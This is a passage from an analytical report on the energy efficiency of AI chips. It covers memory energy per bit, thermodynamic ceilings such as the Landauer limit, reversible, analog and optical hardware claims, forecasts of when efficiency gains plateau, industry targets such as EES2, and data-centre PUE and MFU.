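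The next generations of memory should use somewhat less energy per bit. Samsung claims a 40% improvement in power efficiency for HBM4 over HBM3E, according to Design & Reuse, an industry news site. Starting from 3.44 pJ per bit, that implies 2.1 to 2.5 pJ, depending on whether Samsung means 40% less energy or 40% more data per joule. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung cut the voltage of the connection from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, which by itself would roughly halve the connection's switching energy. The link circuits on the processor should also improve, from 0.63 pJ per bit for HBM3E to 0.38 for HBM4E, based on figures in Tom's Hardware.

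Larger savings require memory much closer to the arithmetic units. *RPU* proposes a small HBM stack that would use 1.45 pJ per bit but hold only 768 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights would need about 46 of them. Memory bonded directly to the processor could use even less energy. At the same Stanford panel, the start-up d-Matrix reported 0.35 pJ per bit from a test chip, and Wittig gave about 0.2 pJ for this type of connection. Wittig's figure probably covers little more than the connection, since opening a memory row alone would use nearly that much.

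The table shows the headroom recalculated with these lower values, using the same baseline of Rubin's arithmetic and memory at 5 pJ per bit. The last column adds the 4-bit cache of Llama 3 8B at 4,096 tokens.

| Memory energy per bit | Training | Text, 256 conversations | Text, 256 conversations, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pJ | 20× | 2.3× | 1.1× |
| 1.45 pJ | 59× | 7.9× | 3.9× |
| 0.35 pJ | 140× | 31× | 16× |

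For text generation, almost all of the gain comes from the memory. These figures assume that the path inside the processor shrinks too. If that path still used 8.5 pJ per bit, as in the A100, replacing the HBM with memory that uses 0.35 pJ per bit would lower the total only from 13.1 to about 8.9 pJ per bit. Stacking the memory above the units that use it would shorten the path but also trap heat.

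Karfakis and colleagues simulated such a chip with the A100's area and arithmetic, limited to 250 watts because of the heat. It generated text 1.85 times as fast as an ordinary 400-watt A100 and trained 1.17 times as fast. If both chips used their full power, the simulated chip would generate about 3 times as much text per joule and do about 1.9 times as much training per joule. The best design for text had no L2 cache, since generating text reuses little data. In a version with better arithmetic circuits, the best design for training kept a quarter of the cache, because removing it would have raised memory traffic 2.6-fold.

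Larger on-chip memory helps training only slowly, because the attainable reuse in large matrix products grows with the square root of on-chip capacity. Doubling the reuse takes four times the memory. Since training reads two matrices, each number would have to be used about 94,000 times for memory and arithmetic to use equal energy at the ceiling. Getting there from 8,192 uses would take roughly 130 times as much on-chip memory. This memory is SRAM, which is shrinking more slowly than logic, according to John Hennessy's slides for a Stanford talk in January 2026. Reading on-chip memory also takes energy. At the A100's 1.6 pJ per bit, even a number read from the memory next to the arithmetic units would have to be used about 15,000 times per read for reading and arithmetic to use equal energy at the ceiling.

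Extra capacity outside the chip can save energy too, even when each bit takes more energy to read, because it makes room for larger batches. In another simulation by Karfakis and colleagues, cheaper GDDR7 memory used 1.4 times as much energy per bit as HBM but had more than three times the capacity. At 6 to 20 tokens per second per user, GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule. Above 20 tokens per second, batches were small with either memory, and HBM produced 12% to 15% more tokens per joule.

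## What could be gained by leaving conventional digital chips behind?

The conventional ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J applies to digital chips that turn the energy of every switch into heat. A machine that worked differently could in principle exceed it. Estimates range from no clear gain to several thousand times the ceiling.

### A ceiling based on the Landauer limit

Davidson and colleagues ask how much arithmetic a joule would buy if a computer lost only the heat that Landauer's principle requires. At room temperature, a joule covers about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. (A more exact figure is 3.5 × 10^20, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, calculate.) An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps and round up to 10:

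3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J

Davidson and colleagues compare this with a current efficiency of about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for an improvement of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly three-million-fold. That baseline was higher than chips achieved in March 2025, when they published the estimate, but Rubin now roughly matches it at FP8, so the estimate is about right for a 2026 chip. They call their work a rough research note.

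Ten erasures is very few for an ordinary circuit. An AND gate turns two bits into one, losing about 1.2 bits on average if its inputs are random. The more precise FP8 layout requires multiplying two four-digit binary numbers, which takes 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each works on its own, they lose nearly 30 bits in total. To lose only ten, the circuit would have to keep its intermediate results and undo them without erasing them, so it would already be partly reversible. With 30 erasures, the ceiling falls to 10^19 FLOP/J.

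The estimate also leaves out memory. With today's memory, the headroom for generating text in 256 conversations at once would be only 2.3-fold, the same as with the conventional ceiling.

### The energy needed for a reliable switch

A switch can approach the Landauer limit only if it erases its bit in a special way. According to *Power dissipation in spintronic devices*, it needs a very specific sequence of clocking. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes simulated magnetic switches that reach the limit when the erasure is slow. A switch that simply pushes the bit from one state to the other must dissipate at least

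kT ln(1/p)

where p is the probability of an error. This is the earlier rule of thumb for thermal errors, solved for the energy. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum for a practical logic switch at about twice that amount.

Mamaluy and colleagues use a floor of about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, for each switching event in logic that must give the same answer every time. Under the doubled formula, this corresponds to one error in about 5 × 10^21 switching events. The floor is not especially cautious, because a chip as large and fast as the H100 would make an error roughly every six minutes at that rate.

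The floor can be combined with the lowest switch count that Ho and colleagues consider, 30 per operation at four bits:

30 × 100 × 4.1 × 10^-21 J ≈ 1.2 × 10^-17 J, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP/J

This is about 2.6 orders of magnitude below Davidson and colleagues' figure. Most of the difference comes from the energy per event, which is 144 times the Landauer limit, and the rest comes from counting 30 events instead of 10. The table shows how the ceiling changes with each assumption.

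| Assumption | Precision | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom over Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 8 bits | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000× |
| 30 erasures at the Landauer limit | 8 bits | 1 × 10^19 | 1,000,000× |
| 30 switches at 14 kT | 4 bits | 6 × 10^17 | 30,000× |
| 30 switches at 100 kT | 4 bits | 8 × 10^16 | 4,100× |
| 300 switches at 100 kT | 4 bits | 8 × 10^15 | 410× |
| 3,000 switches at 100 kT | 4 bits | 8 × 10^14 | 41× |

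With 300 switches, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, the ceiling is less than twice their result for conventional chips. A new kind of switch would therefore add little if the circuit still needed hundreds of switches this reliable. None of the rows includes wires, and adding 30 of them with Ho and colleagues' midpoint values would lower the 8 × 10^16 figure to 5.6 × 10^16.

### What error-tolerant work could save

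Neural networks may not need such reliable switches. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) relates a switch's error rate to its minimum energy and shows that a switch can use less energy than the Landauer limit if it is allowed to end up in the wrong state sometimes. Mamaluy and colleagues likewise expect error-tolerant workloads such as inference to run below 100 kT. There is some reason to think networks would tolerate these errors, since engineers often deliberately add noise during training and many networks work with very low-precision numbers.

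Tolerating more errors saves a limited amount of energy, because the energy depends only on the logarithm of the error rate. Allowing one error in every 1,000 switches instead of one in 5 × 10^21 cuts the energy from 100 kT to about 14 kT. This factor of seven recovers less than one of the 2.6 orders of magnitude. With 30 switches per operation, about 3% of operations would contain an error.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In the FP8 layout with four exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 256, and an error in a memory address could make the chip fetch the wrong data. A designer would probably keep those parts reliable and save energy only on the less important digits.

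### The Sandia target

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 fJ per operation, which is 100 to 10,000 times below their figure for today's systems but much more modest than the Landauer limit. The target is equivalent to 10^13 to 10^15 operations per joule. Even the top of that range is below the conventional ceiling at FP4 and close to the ceiling at FP8 (1.2 × 10^15). But the target includes data movement, which the conventional ceiling leaves out, so it is harder to reach than it appears from these numbers.

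They argue that a better digital switch would not be enough on its own. Even the most efficient 8-bit multiply-accumulate takes about 100 fJ in logic, at the upper edge of the band, because it involves thousands of switching events and the wires between the switches. The wires are the stronger part of this argument. If they use half of the energy, a perfect switch would only lower the total from 100 fJ to 50 fJ.

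The number of switches matters less than implied. At 0.4 aJ each, 2,500 switches would use 1 fJ in total, which is the bottom of the range.

Their alternative is to do the arithmetic with far fewer events. In one analog design, a cell of two transistors and a capacitor performs a multiply-accumulate with a few charge transfers. They say that such a cell falls within the band at the device level. It would need different wires, and transistors designed for different qualities, such as a smooth response and the ability to hold a charge.

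### What reversible computing would change in principle

All the ceilings above assume that each operation destroys information, but operations don't have to. As *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to convert any computation into a reversible one with the same result. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its working memory without destroying information.

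Landauer's limit then applies only to the inputs and results that the machine eventually overwrites. In a product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, each entry of the result takes 16,384 operations. If the machine later erased one 8-bit input and one 8-bit result per entry, it would erase about 0.001 bits per operation. That is a ten-thousandth of Davidson and colleagues' figure and would raise the ceiling to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP/J. The erasures have to be included because, as Takahashi and Hayashi point out, a reversible machine can seem to use almost no energy if it receives blank memory from outside and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it.

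Real circuits are far from this regime. The practical approach, called adiabatic logic, moves charge gradually and returns part of its energy to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool for such circuits, puts the switching energy of ordinary CMOS about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. (Mamaluy and colleagues' 30 to 50 aJ for a single transistor is only about four orders above it, so the larger figure presumably includes more of the circuit.) Erasing bits matters even this far above the limit, because a circuit can return a charge safely only if it still has the information about where the charge is. A circuit that has erased that information loses the full switching energy, not just the Landauer minimum.

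Adiabatic circuits need several carefully timed power signals and often more transistors, wiring and area. They also lose less energy the more slowly they run, so saving electricity takes more silicon to do the same work in the same time. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) notes that adiabatic CMOS still moves thousands of kT at each logic node. He proposes using electron spins instead, and estimates about 100 kT ln 2 per gate at 4 kelvin with the losses assumed for a demonstrated device.

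Cooling cancels much of that gain. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. Including that work, each gate uses about 0.3 aJ, close to the 0.4 aJ floor for one ordinary switch. Loss also describes a better design that could use less than kT ln 2 per gate, and he considers it within reach of existing devices. With ideal cooling, its total would be at least a hundred times lower than 0.3 aJ.

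### Claimed and measured gains

Developers of unconventional hardware often claim very large gains. The table lists some of their claims beside the best result reported for a working chip or system. None of these results is an independent comparison with a current GPU on a large language model, and no such comparison seems to have been published.

| Hardware | Headline claim | Best reported result |
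|---|---|---|
| Reversible chips | Up to 4,000× energy efficiency | 1.4×, small test chip |
| Analog resistor networks | "Potentially" 1,000,000× less energy | Laboratory circuits only |
| Ising machines | Over 1,000× the speed of a CPU | 10–100× less energy than a CPU |
| ACCEL, optical and analog | 53,000× the H100's efficiency | One image-sorting task |
| PACE, optical | – | 1.7× the H100 at FP16, 0.8× at FP8 |
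| Q.ANT, optical | Up to 90× less power | 50× the matrix throughput of its own predecessor |
| Lumai, optical | 10× less power, 50× the speed | Apparently none yet |

The claim for reversible chips comes from research by Michael Frank at Sandia, as reported by Fanatical Futurist (2025). The British start-up Vaire has built a chip, Ice River, that recovers some of the energy it uses. TechRadar reports that in an August 2025 test it used about 30% less energy than a standard processor, a 1.4-fold gain in energy efficiency. Vaire had earlier said that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified this. Vaire's technology chief told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple, consisting of shift registers and adders.

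The next two rows come from *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work for Normal Computing, which develops such chips. An Ising machine searches for the best settings of many two-valued variables that affect one another. The thousandfold speedup was for a problem with 1,440 variables, and the energy saving was for a different machine. Both comparisons are with ordinary processors, which are poor baselines for AI. Aifer and colleagues also say that prototypes often can't keep the same speedup on larger problems, because moving data on and off the chip takes too long.

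They add that the rest of the workload limits the gain. If a special chip takes over the work that used a share x of the original energy, the whole system can become at most 1/(1 − x) times as efficient, or ten times for a share of 90%. For a millionfold gain, the chip would have to take over the work that used all but a millionth of the energy.

ACCEL's efficiency figure depends heavily on how operations are counted. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 74,800 TOPS/W on a task with three image classes, with over 99% of the operations assigned to the optics. These are equivalent operations, meaning the arithmetic that a digital computer would need to do the same job. An ordinary chip would look extraordinary by a similar standard. Aifer and colleagues note that simulating the detailed behaviour of a single NOT gate for one clock cycle can take millions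 of operations. Neither the gate nor ACCEL's optics can use these equivalent operations for arbitrary tasks, such as running a language model.

PACE allows a more useful comparison because its operations are counted as multiply-accumulates. It reaches 2.38 TOPS/W when its lasers' power is included and 4.21 when it is excluded. The H100 reaches 1.41 at FP16 and 2.8 at FP8, and Rubin reaches 9.7 at FP8. FP8 is the closer match because PACE's results have about 7.6 effective bits. However, Hadia and colleagues warn that the two aren't equivalent and that ratios like these don't demonstrate an advantage in real applications.

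Converting between analog and digital signals explains much of the gap between claims and results. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) finds that analog in-memory designs have efficient cores, but their converters make them use more energy per operation than digital designs at system level. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a converter's energy doubles with each extra bit. Summing twice as many products in a larger analog array halves the number of conversions per multiplication, but keeping the sum exact requires one more bit, which doubles the energy of each conversion. A larger array therefore saves energy this way only if the hardware can round the sum.

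Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about designs that limit these overheads. In their simulation, which includes converters, lasers and memory, one optical design is more energy-efficient than the B200. Some of the researchers developed that design, and nobody has yet confirmed the result with a complete machine.

Commercial optical systems have reached outside users. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) announces the installation of the company's second-generation processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Photonics Online (2026) published the company's benchmark results, which compare these processors with Q.ANT's first generation and so provide little evidence of how they compare with GPUs. According to Jon Peddie Research, the company is aiming at image processing and physics simulations, and its chief executive concedes that the return on investment for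 language models remains elusive.

Better evidence may come from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding a laboratory to test new hardware on real workloads. ARIA (2026) says it is committing £50 million, with at least £20 million more from the government. The laboratory has installed Lumai's optical system, but ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page repeats the 90% power saving without giving a measurement. The agency isn't wholly disinterested, since its *Scaling Compute* (2025) tender aims to show that the hardware for training large models could cost a thousandth as much. The programme's director, Suraj Bramhavar, is also one of Aifer's co-authors. He told IT Brief UK that the laboratory would give start-ups a "rigorous, independent platform" to prove their hardware.

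## When would the ceiling be reached?

Turning headroom into a date takes one more assumption, a growth rate:

years to the ceiling = log(headroom) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth)

At Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year, using up Ho and colleagues' 207-fold headroom over the H100 would take about 16 years. NVIDIA launched the H100 in 2022, so its successors would reach the ceiling in about 2038. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 2033 to 2043. The range is fairly narrow because growth compounds. A ceiling five times as high would delay the date by less than five years.

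The growth rate can matter more. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points and with the slower rates that recent hardware suggests.

| Starting point | Headroom | Growth a year | Central date | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 207× | 40% (Epoch's trend) | 2038 | 2033–2043 |
| H100, FP16 | 207× | 25% (whole AI supercomputers) | 2046 | 2039–2053 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 240× | 40% (Epoch's trend) | 2042 | 2038–2047 |
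| Rubin, FP8 | 120× | 36% (H100 to Rubin) | 2042 | 2036–2047 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 130× | 12% (H100 to Rubin) | 2069 | 2055–2083 |

The last row is a poor forecast because FP16 efficiency probably stalled when designers devoted chip area to lower-precision formats. The two rows above it are more useful. They start from a 2026 chip and give a central date in the early 2040s, a few years later than the usual calculation, which starts from the H100.

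### Why progress would probably slow first

All these dates rest on the assumption that efficiency grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling and then stops. Growth is more likely to slow gradually, partly because the energy that designers aren't reducing becomes a larger share of the total.

Slow progress in memory could hold back total efficiency even if arithmetic keeps improving. In a large matrix multiplication during training, Rubin's arithmetic uses about 52 fJ per operation and reading from main memory uses about 2.4 fJ. If arithmetic improves by 40% a year and memory doesn't improve at all, total efficiency rises by 38% in the first year. After ten years arithmetic uses only 1.8 fJ, less than memory does, and the next year's 40% gain in arithmetic raises total efficiency by just 14%. Over the decade the chip becomes 13 times as efficient instead of 29. Memory will improve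 too, but it would have to keep pace with arithmetic to prevent the slowdown.

Chips have already been through one such slowdown. For about three decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, which is called Dennard scaling. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of its old value, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each has 0.7 of the capacitance. Lowering the voltage to 0.7 as well cuts the switching energy, CV², to 0.7³, or about a third. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024), a draft from the US Department of Energy, dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005 or 2006, when lower voltages and smaller dimensions made transistors leak too much current. Efficiency kept improving after that, but more slowly.

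Mamaluy and colleagues note that each new generation still lowers the switching energy because its capacitance is smaller. With the voltage fixed, though, the same shrink cuts the energy only to 0.7 times its previous value. If manufacturers managed one such shrink every two years, transistors would become about 20% more efficient a year, and chip design would have to supply the other half of a 40% annual trend.

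The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used also implies a slower pace. Under its projections for 2037, the wires alone would limit chips to about 12 times Rubin's FP4 efficiency, which works out to a gain of 25% a year from 2026. At 40% a year, chips would reach that limit by about 2033, and further progress would need lower voltages or better wires than the roadmap projects.

### Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model

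In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used a different method to estimate a date for the ceiling. Their model, published as Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, forecasts how fast a single GPU can get if transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of a silicon atom. It doesn't estimate energy.

They fitted the model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. From 21 candidate features they kept six that plausibly cause higher speed, and then chose two of those, the number of cores and the process size. (A core here is one of a GPU's many small arithmetic units. Process size is the manufacturer's label for a generation, such as 5 nanometres.) A statistical criterion that penalises complicated models favoured this pair. The fitted equation is

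log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

and it accounts for 95% of the variation in the data. In their data the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years.

The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. For process size, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu draw on published minimum dimensions, which range from about 0.7 to 3 nm. The low end comes from a 2020 prototype transistor whose fin, or raised channel, was about that thin. They treat 0.7 nm as a hard boundary and put most of the probability below 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm.

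Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. The lowest count for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU that researchers had used in large machine-learning experiments was about 2.5 million. In the model, the second limit, on transistors per core, falls mostly between those values.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates. Growth typically slows in about 2030, when transistors stop shrinking, and ends in about 2033, when cores can't be built with fewer transistors. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. This figure counts FP32 operations on the ordinary cores, so it excludes the matrix units that perform most AI computation.

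The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a GPU's peak speed is its number of arithmetic units multiplied by its clock rate and the operations each unit does per cycle. A count of cores should therefore predict speed well, and it accounts for 94% of the variation on its own. In the model, shrinking transistors matters mainly because it makes room for more cores. Growth in cores supplied about 80% of the historical rise in speed, according to the fitted coefficients, and going from 4 nm to 1.5 nm with the same number of cores would make a GPU only 1.5 times as fast.

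Process size is also hard to compare with the size of an atom. Neighbouring gates in a "3-nanometre" process are 48 nm apart. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that the label is a made-up term, but they found that it had closely tracked the transistor's smallest real dimension. That supports extending the trend for a few years, but it doesn't show that manufacturers will run out of smaller labels once one dimension reaches its minimum.

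The forecast depends heavily on the fitted trends. When the authors modelled the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the plateau moved to 2032–2044 and rose to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, although physical limits should be the same for both. The results differed because median GPUs had been improving faster, and the authors think the median-GPU estimate is too high.

### How the plateau compares with 2026 chips

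The H100 reaches 67 teraFLOPS at FP32 on its ordinary cores. The forecast plateau is 1.5 to 15 times as high, which leaves far less room for improvement than the 207-fold energy ceiling. Both figures can be right, because a chip that gets no faster can still use less power.

AI chips already exceed the plateau by using matrix units at lower precision. The H100's matrix units reached the plateau's upper end, 10^15 FLOP/s, at FP16 in the year the model came out. Rubin reaches 4 × 10^15 at FP16 and 3.5 × 10^16 at FP4. FP32 speed could therefore level off simply because designers prefer to use chip area for matrix units, and the FP32 figure alone would not show whether a physical limit was responsible.

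Recent GPUs also break the model's assumption that GPU size stays roughly constant. The B200, for example, joins two of the largest possible pieces of silicon in one package. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu anticipated larger chips but argued that these would raise speed per GPU without raising speed per dollar. They did not model stacked chips or heat. They thought progress was more likely to slow than to end at the plateau, since other technologies might take over.

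### The conversion to FLOP per dollar

The model's authors also state the plateau as 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so

10^14 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^7 s ≈ 10^22 FLOP

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^7 s ≈ 10^23 FLOP

These are the operations one GPU performs in its lifetime. They equal operations per dollar only if the GPU costs one dollar. The calculation seems to be missing the division by price.

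At the $30,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for an H100, the range becomes 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The H100 itself provides about 2 × 10^17 at FP32 on the same terms, so the published range would imply a gain of about 50,000- to 500,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that speed per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs. At that pace, such a gain would take 39 to 47 years, which can't fit a model in which progress ends by 2035. The error doesn't affect the forecast of speed, but anyone who uses the published per-dollar figure will overestimate FLOP per dollar by a factor equal to the GPU's price in dollars.

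### Veedrac's estimate and its review

In late 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that transistors had more room to shrink than the industry's pessimists believed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu summarise the estimate as a likely 20- to 100-fold gain in density, depending on whether manufacturers can stack transistors in layers without large overheads for wiring and power. The lower figure follows from the industry roadmap of the time, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with about 50 million in NVIDIA's GPUs when Veedrac wrote.

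A 20-fold gain in transistor density improves energy efficiency by much less than 20-fold. Shrinking transistors enough to achieve that gain shortens each side by a factor of about 4.5, and at a fixed voltage the switching energy falls by roughly the same factor. Stacking transistors fits more of them into a given area and can shorten the wires between them, but it doesn't reduce the energy each transistor uses per switch.

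Veedrac's *The pace of progress, 4 years later* checks the forecast against what happened. The densest chips were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1, the leader in 2021. Veedrac's earlier fit, a doubling every 2.5 years, implied that density would roughly triple in four years. Some of the shortfall is due to timing, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and TSMC's 2-nanometre chips were in production but not yet on sale. The review adds that density had often been about as far behind the trend just before a major new generation.

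On-chip memory did worse. SRAM, which chip makers build from ordinary transistors, didn't shrink at all between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the N3E version of its 3-nanometre process. TSMC and Intel both claim their next generation will raise SRAM density by a little under 20%. Veedrac concedes having underestimated this problem. SRAM density matters for energy because larger on-chip memories are one of the main ways to avoid reading from HBM. DRAM did slightly better than Veedrac had expected, with density doubling about every ten years.

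In the review, Veedrac also grades a forecast about energy efficiency that Jacob Cannell made in a comment on the original essay. Cannell gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do a hundred times as many. Veedrac was more pessimistic. For the review, Veedrac asked Anthropic's model Claude how large the gain had been so far. Claude's estimate was 2.9-fold for both FP16 and 8-bit integers, which matches the gain from the A100 to the B200 at FP16.

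With Rubin, the result now depends on precision. Rubin is 2.8 times as efficient as the A100 at 16 bits and about 6.2 times as efficient at 8 bits, if an FP8 operation counts the same as an 8-bit integer one. To reach Cannell's tenfold gain by 2028, efficiency at 8 bits would have to rise another 27% a year for two years, which is slower than the recent trend. At 16 bits it would have to rise a further 3.6-fold, which looks out of reach by then.

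### The industry roadmap keeps moving

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is the chip industry's shared forecast of dimensions, voltages and materials. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu quote its 2022 edition as predicting that basic dimensions would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028.

Veedrac's review finds that the roadmap's projected date for a half-pitch of 8 nm has moved from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm now projected for 2034. (Half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next in the densest layer.) The 8 nm date moved back five years in about four years, so the target has come no closer.

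The roadmap attributes the delay to manufacturers finding other ways to pack circuits together, such as supplying power from the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without making any feature smaller. Veedrac leaves open whether shrinking has become too hard or easier improvements keep postponing the need for it. Which explanation is right matters less for energy than for density. In either case, a smaller circuit has shorter wires, but a transistor whose own dimensions stay the same keeps its gate capacitance, and so most of its switching energy.

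Forecasters did better on link speeds between chips. Veedrac judges that the industry met, and may have beaten, the ambitious bandwidth targets cited in the 2021 essay.

### The US Department of Energy's thousandfold target

The Department of Energy launched its efficiency programme, EES2, in 2022. By the time of the 2024 draft, 65 organisations had signed its pledge, including AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft.

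Mamaluy and colleagues describe the target as 100-fold in the first decade and 1,000-fold in two. A hundredfold gain in ten years takes growth of 58% a year. The second decade would then need only a further tenfold, or 26% a year. Kaarsberg and Shankar, whose draft Mamaluy and colleagues cite, give a different path, a steady doubling every two years:

| Year | Gain at a doubling every two years |
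|---|---|
| 4 | 4× |
| 10 | 32× |
| 13 | about 100× |
| 20 | 1,024× |

That is 41% a year throughout, practically the same as Epoch AI's existing trend for AI chips, so these chips would meet the target if the trend continued for another twenty years. Rubin's gain over the H100 was slightly below that pace at FP8 and well below it at FP16.

The deadline varies between documents. Kaarsberg and Shankar ask where the industry should be in 2043, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge* calls for a 1,000-fold improvement by 2040. Meeting the 2040 deadline would require improvement of 47% a year from the launch in 2022.

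Kaarsberg and Shankar explain the thousandfold goal as the result of ten doublings, not as a physical limit, and say the industry can reach it because it has done so before. The roadmap lists 55 technologies for researchers to beat, none of which would reach the goal alone, and they state that it isn't a forecast. In the near term they favour chips whose instructions are as simple as the task allows, and they give GPUs as a successful example. Later they look to new devices such as the tunnel transistor, which could switch at a lower voltage than present designs, and eventually to hardware and software designed together from the start.

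The target is easier to reconcile with the ceiling because it includes software. A thousandfold gain over the H100 from chips alone would be possible only if the ceiling were near the top of Ho and colleagues' range. If chips improved 207-fold, the central estimate, software would have to supply the remaining factor of about five. Counting software also makes success harder to judge, because the result depends on which programs one runs before and after. EES2 plans to build a testing facility to compare AI workloads on different chips, and to check progress every two years. The programme was still recruiting in 2026, when the registration page for *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2)*, a September meeting at Stanford, announced another pledge signing.

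### Targets set by chip makers

AMD has set itself a much faster pace. According to Kaarsberg and Shankar, it first aimed to make its chips 30 times as efficient by 2025, then raised the goal to 100 times by 2027 after signing the pledge. To go from 30 to 100 times in two years, efficiency would have to grow 83% a year. The draft's summary doesn't give the starting year, number format or workload for either goal, and each of these can change the result several-fold.

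The gain in efficiency depends heavily on the number format. According to AMD's specifications, peak efficiency rises at most 1.4-fold at FP16 and at most 2.8-fold at FP8 from the MI355X to the MI455X. AMD could therefore be well ahead of an 83% pace at FP8 and well behind it at FP16.

An Intel projection has the same weakness. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu report that in 2022 Intel expected chips to reach 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030. The H100 reached that speed at FP16 in 2022, but a chip would have to be 15 times as fast as the H100 to reach it at FP32 on ordinary cores.

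## How much is lost between the chip and the electricity meter?

Peak FLOP/J describes the chip alone. The electricity meter also measures the energy used by host processors, network equipment, power converters and cooling, including while chips wait for data. Perfect facilities and software could probably make a large training run about 2.5 to 7 times as efficient. Text generation falls much further short of peak efficiency, partly because producing replies quickly uses the chips less efficiently.

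### Cooling and power conversion

Operators track these losses with PUE:

PUE = total electricity of the site ÷ electricity that reaches the computing equipment

Google reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 across its data centres for 2025. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives the same figure for 2024. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only 8% of the electricity, so the best sites have little left to gain from reducing it.

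Ordinary sites have more to gain. According to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, the company's data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, which implies an average PUE of about 1.5. Google put the average at 1.55 in its 2023 report, so the industry seems to have improved little since. An average site that matched Google's PUE would use 29% less electricity for the same computing.

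Liquid cooling is one way to lower PUE. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. Rubin accepts coolant at 45 °C, so a purpose-built site can run without chillers. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) nevertheless assumes the same PUE for all liquid-cooled systems, because operators design most data centres for a mix of equipment.

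PUE can mislead because it depends on where the operator draws the line between computing and overhead. An older Google page, *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, notes that the company's best site could claim less than 1.06 under a looser interpretation common in the industry. Google's reported fleet average at the time, with all overhead included, was 1.10.

PUE can get worse even when a data center uses less power for the same computing. Suppose servers draw 100 kW, including 10 kW for their built-in fans, and the building adds 15 kW of overhead. The fans count as computing equipment because they sit inside the servers, so the PUE is 115 ÷ 100 = 1.15. If liquid cooling replaces the fans with 3 kW of pumps that belong to the building, total power falls from 115 to 108 kW, but the PUE rises to 108 ÷ 90 = 1.20. Idle servers also count as computing equipment, so a site can have an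 excellent PUE while doing very little computing.

### How much of its peak a training run uses

Model FLOP utilisation measures the useful arithmetic:

MFU = (FLOP the model needs per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training takes about six FLOP per token for every weight the token uses, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust its weights. Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and the cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50% on chips of the H100's generation. Fu puts MFU at only about 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4.

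DeepSeek and Meta trained these two models largely in FP8. An H100 that does 400 teraFLOPS of useful work has an MFU of 40% against its FP16 peak and 20% against its FP8 peak, so the newer runs aren't necessarily twice as wasteful.

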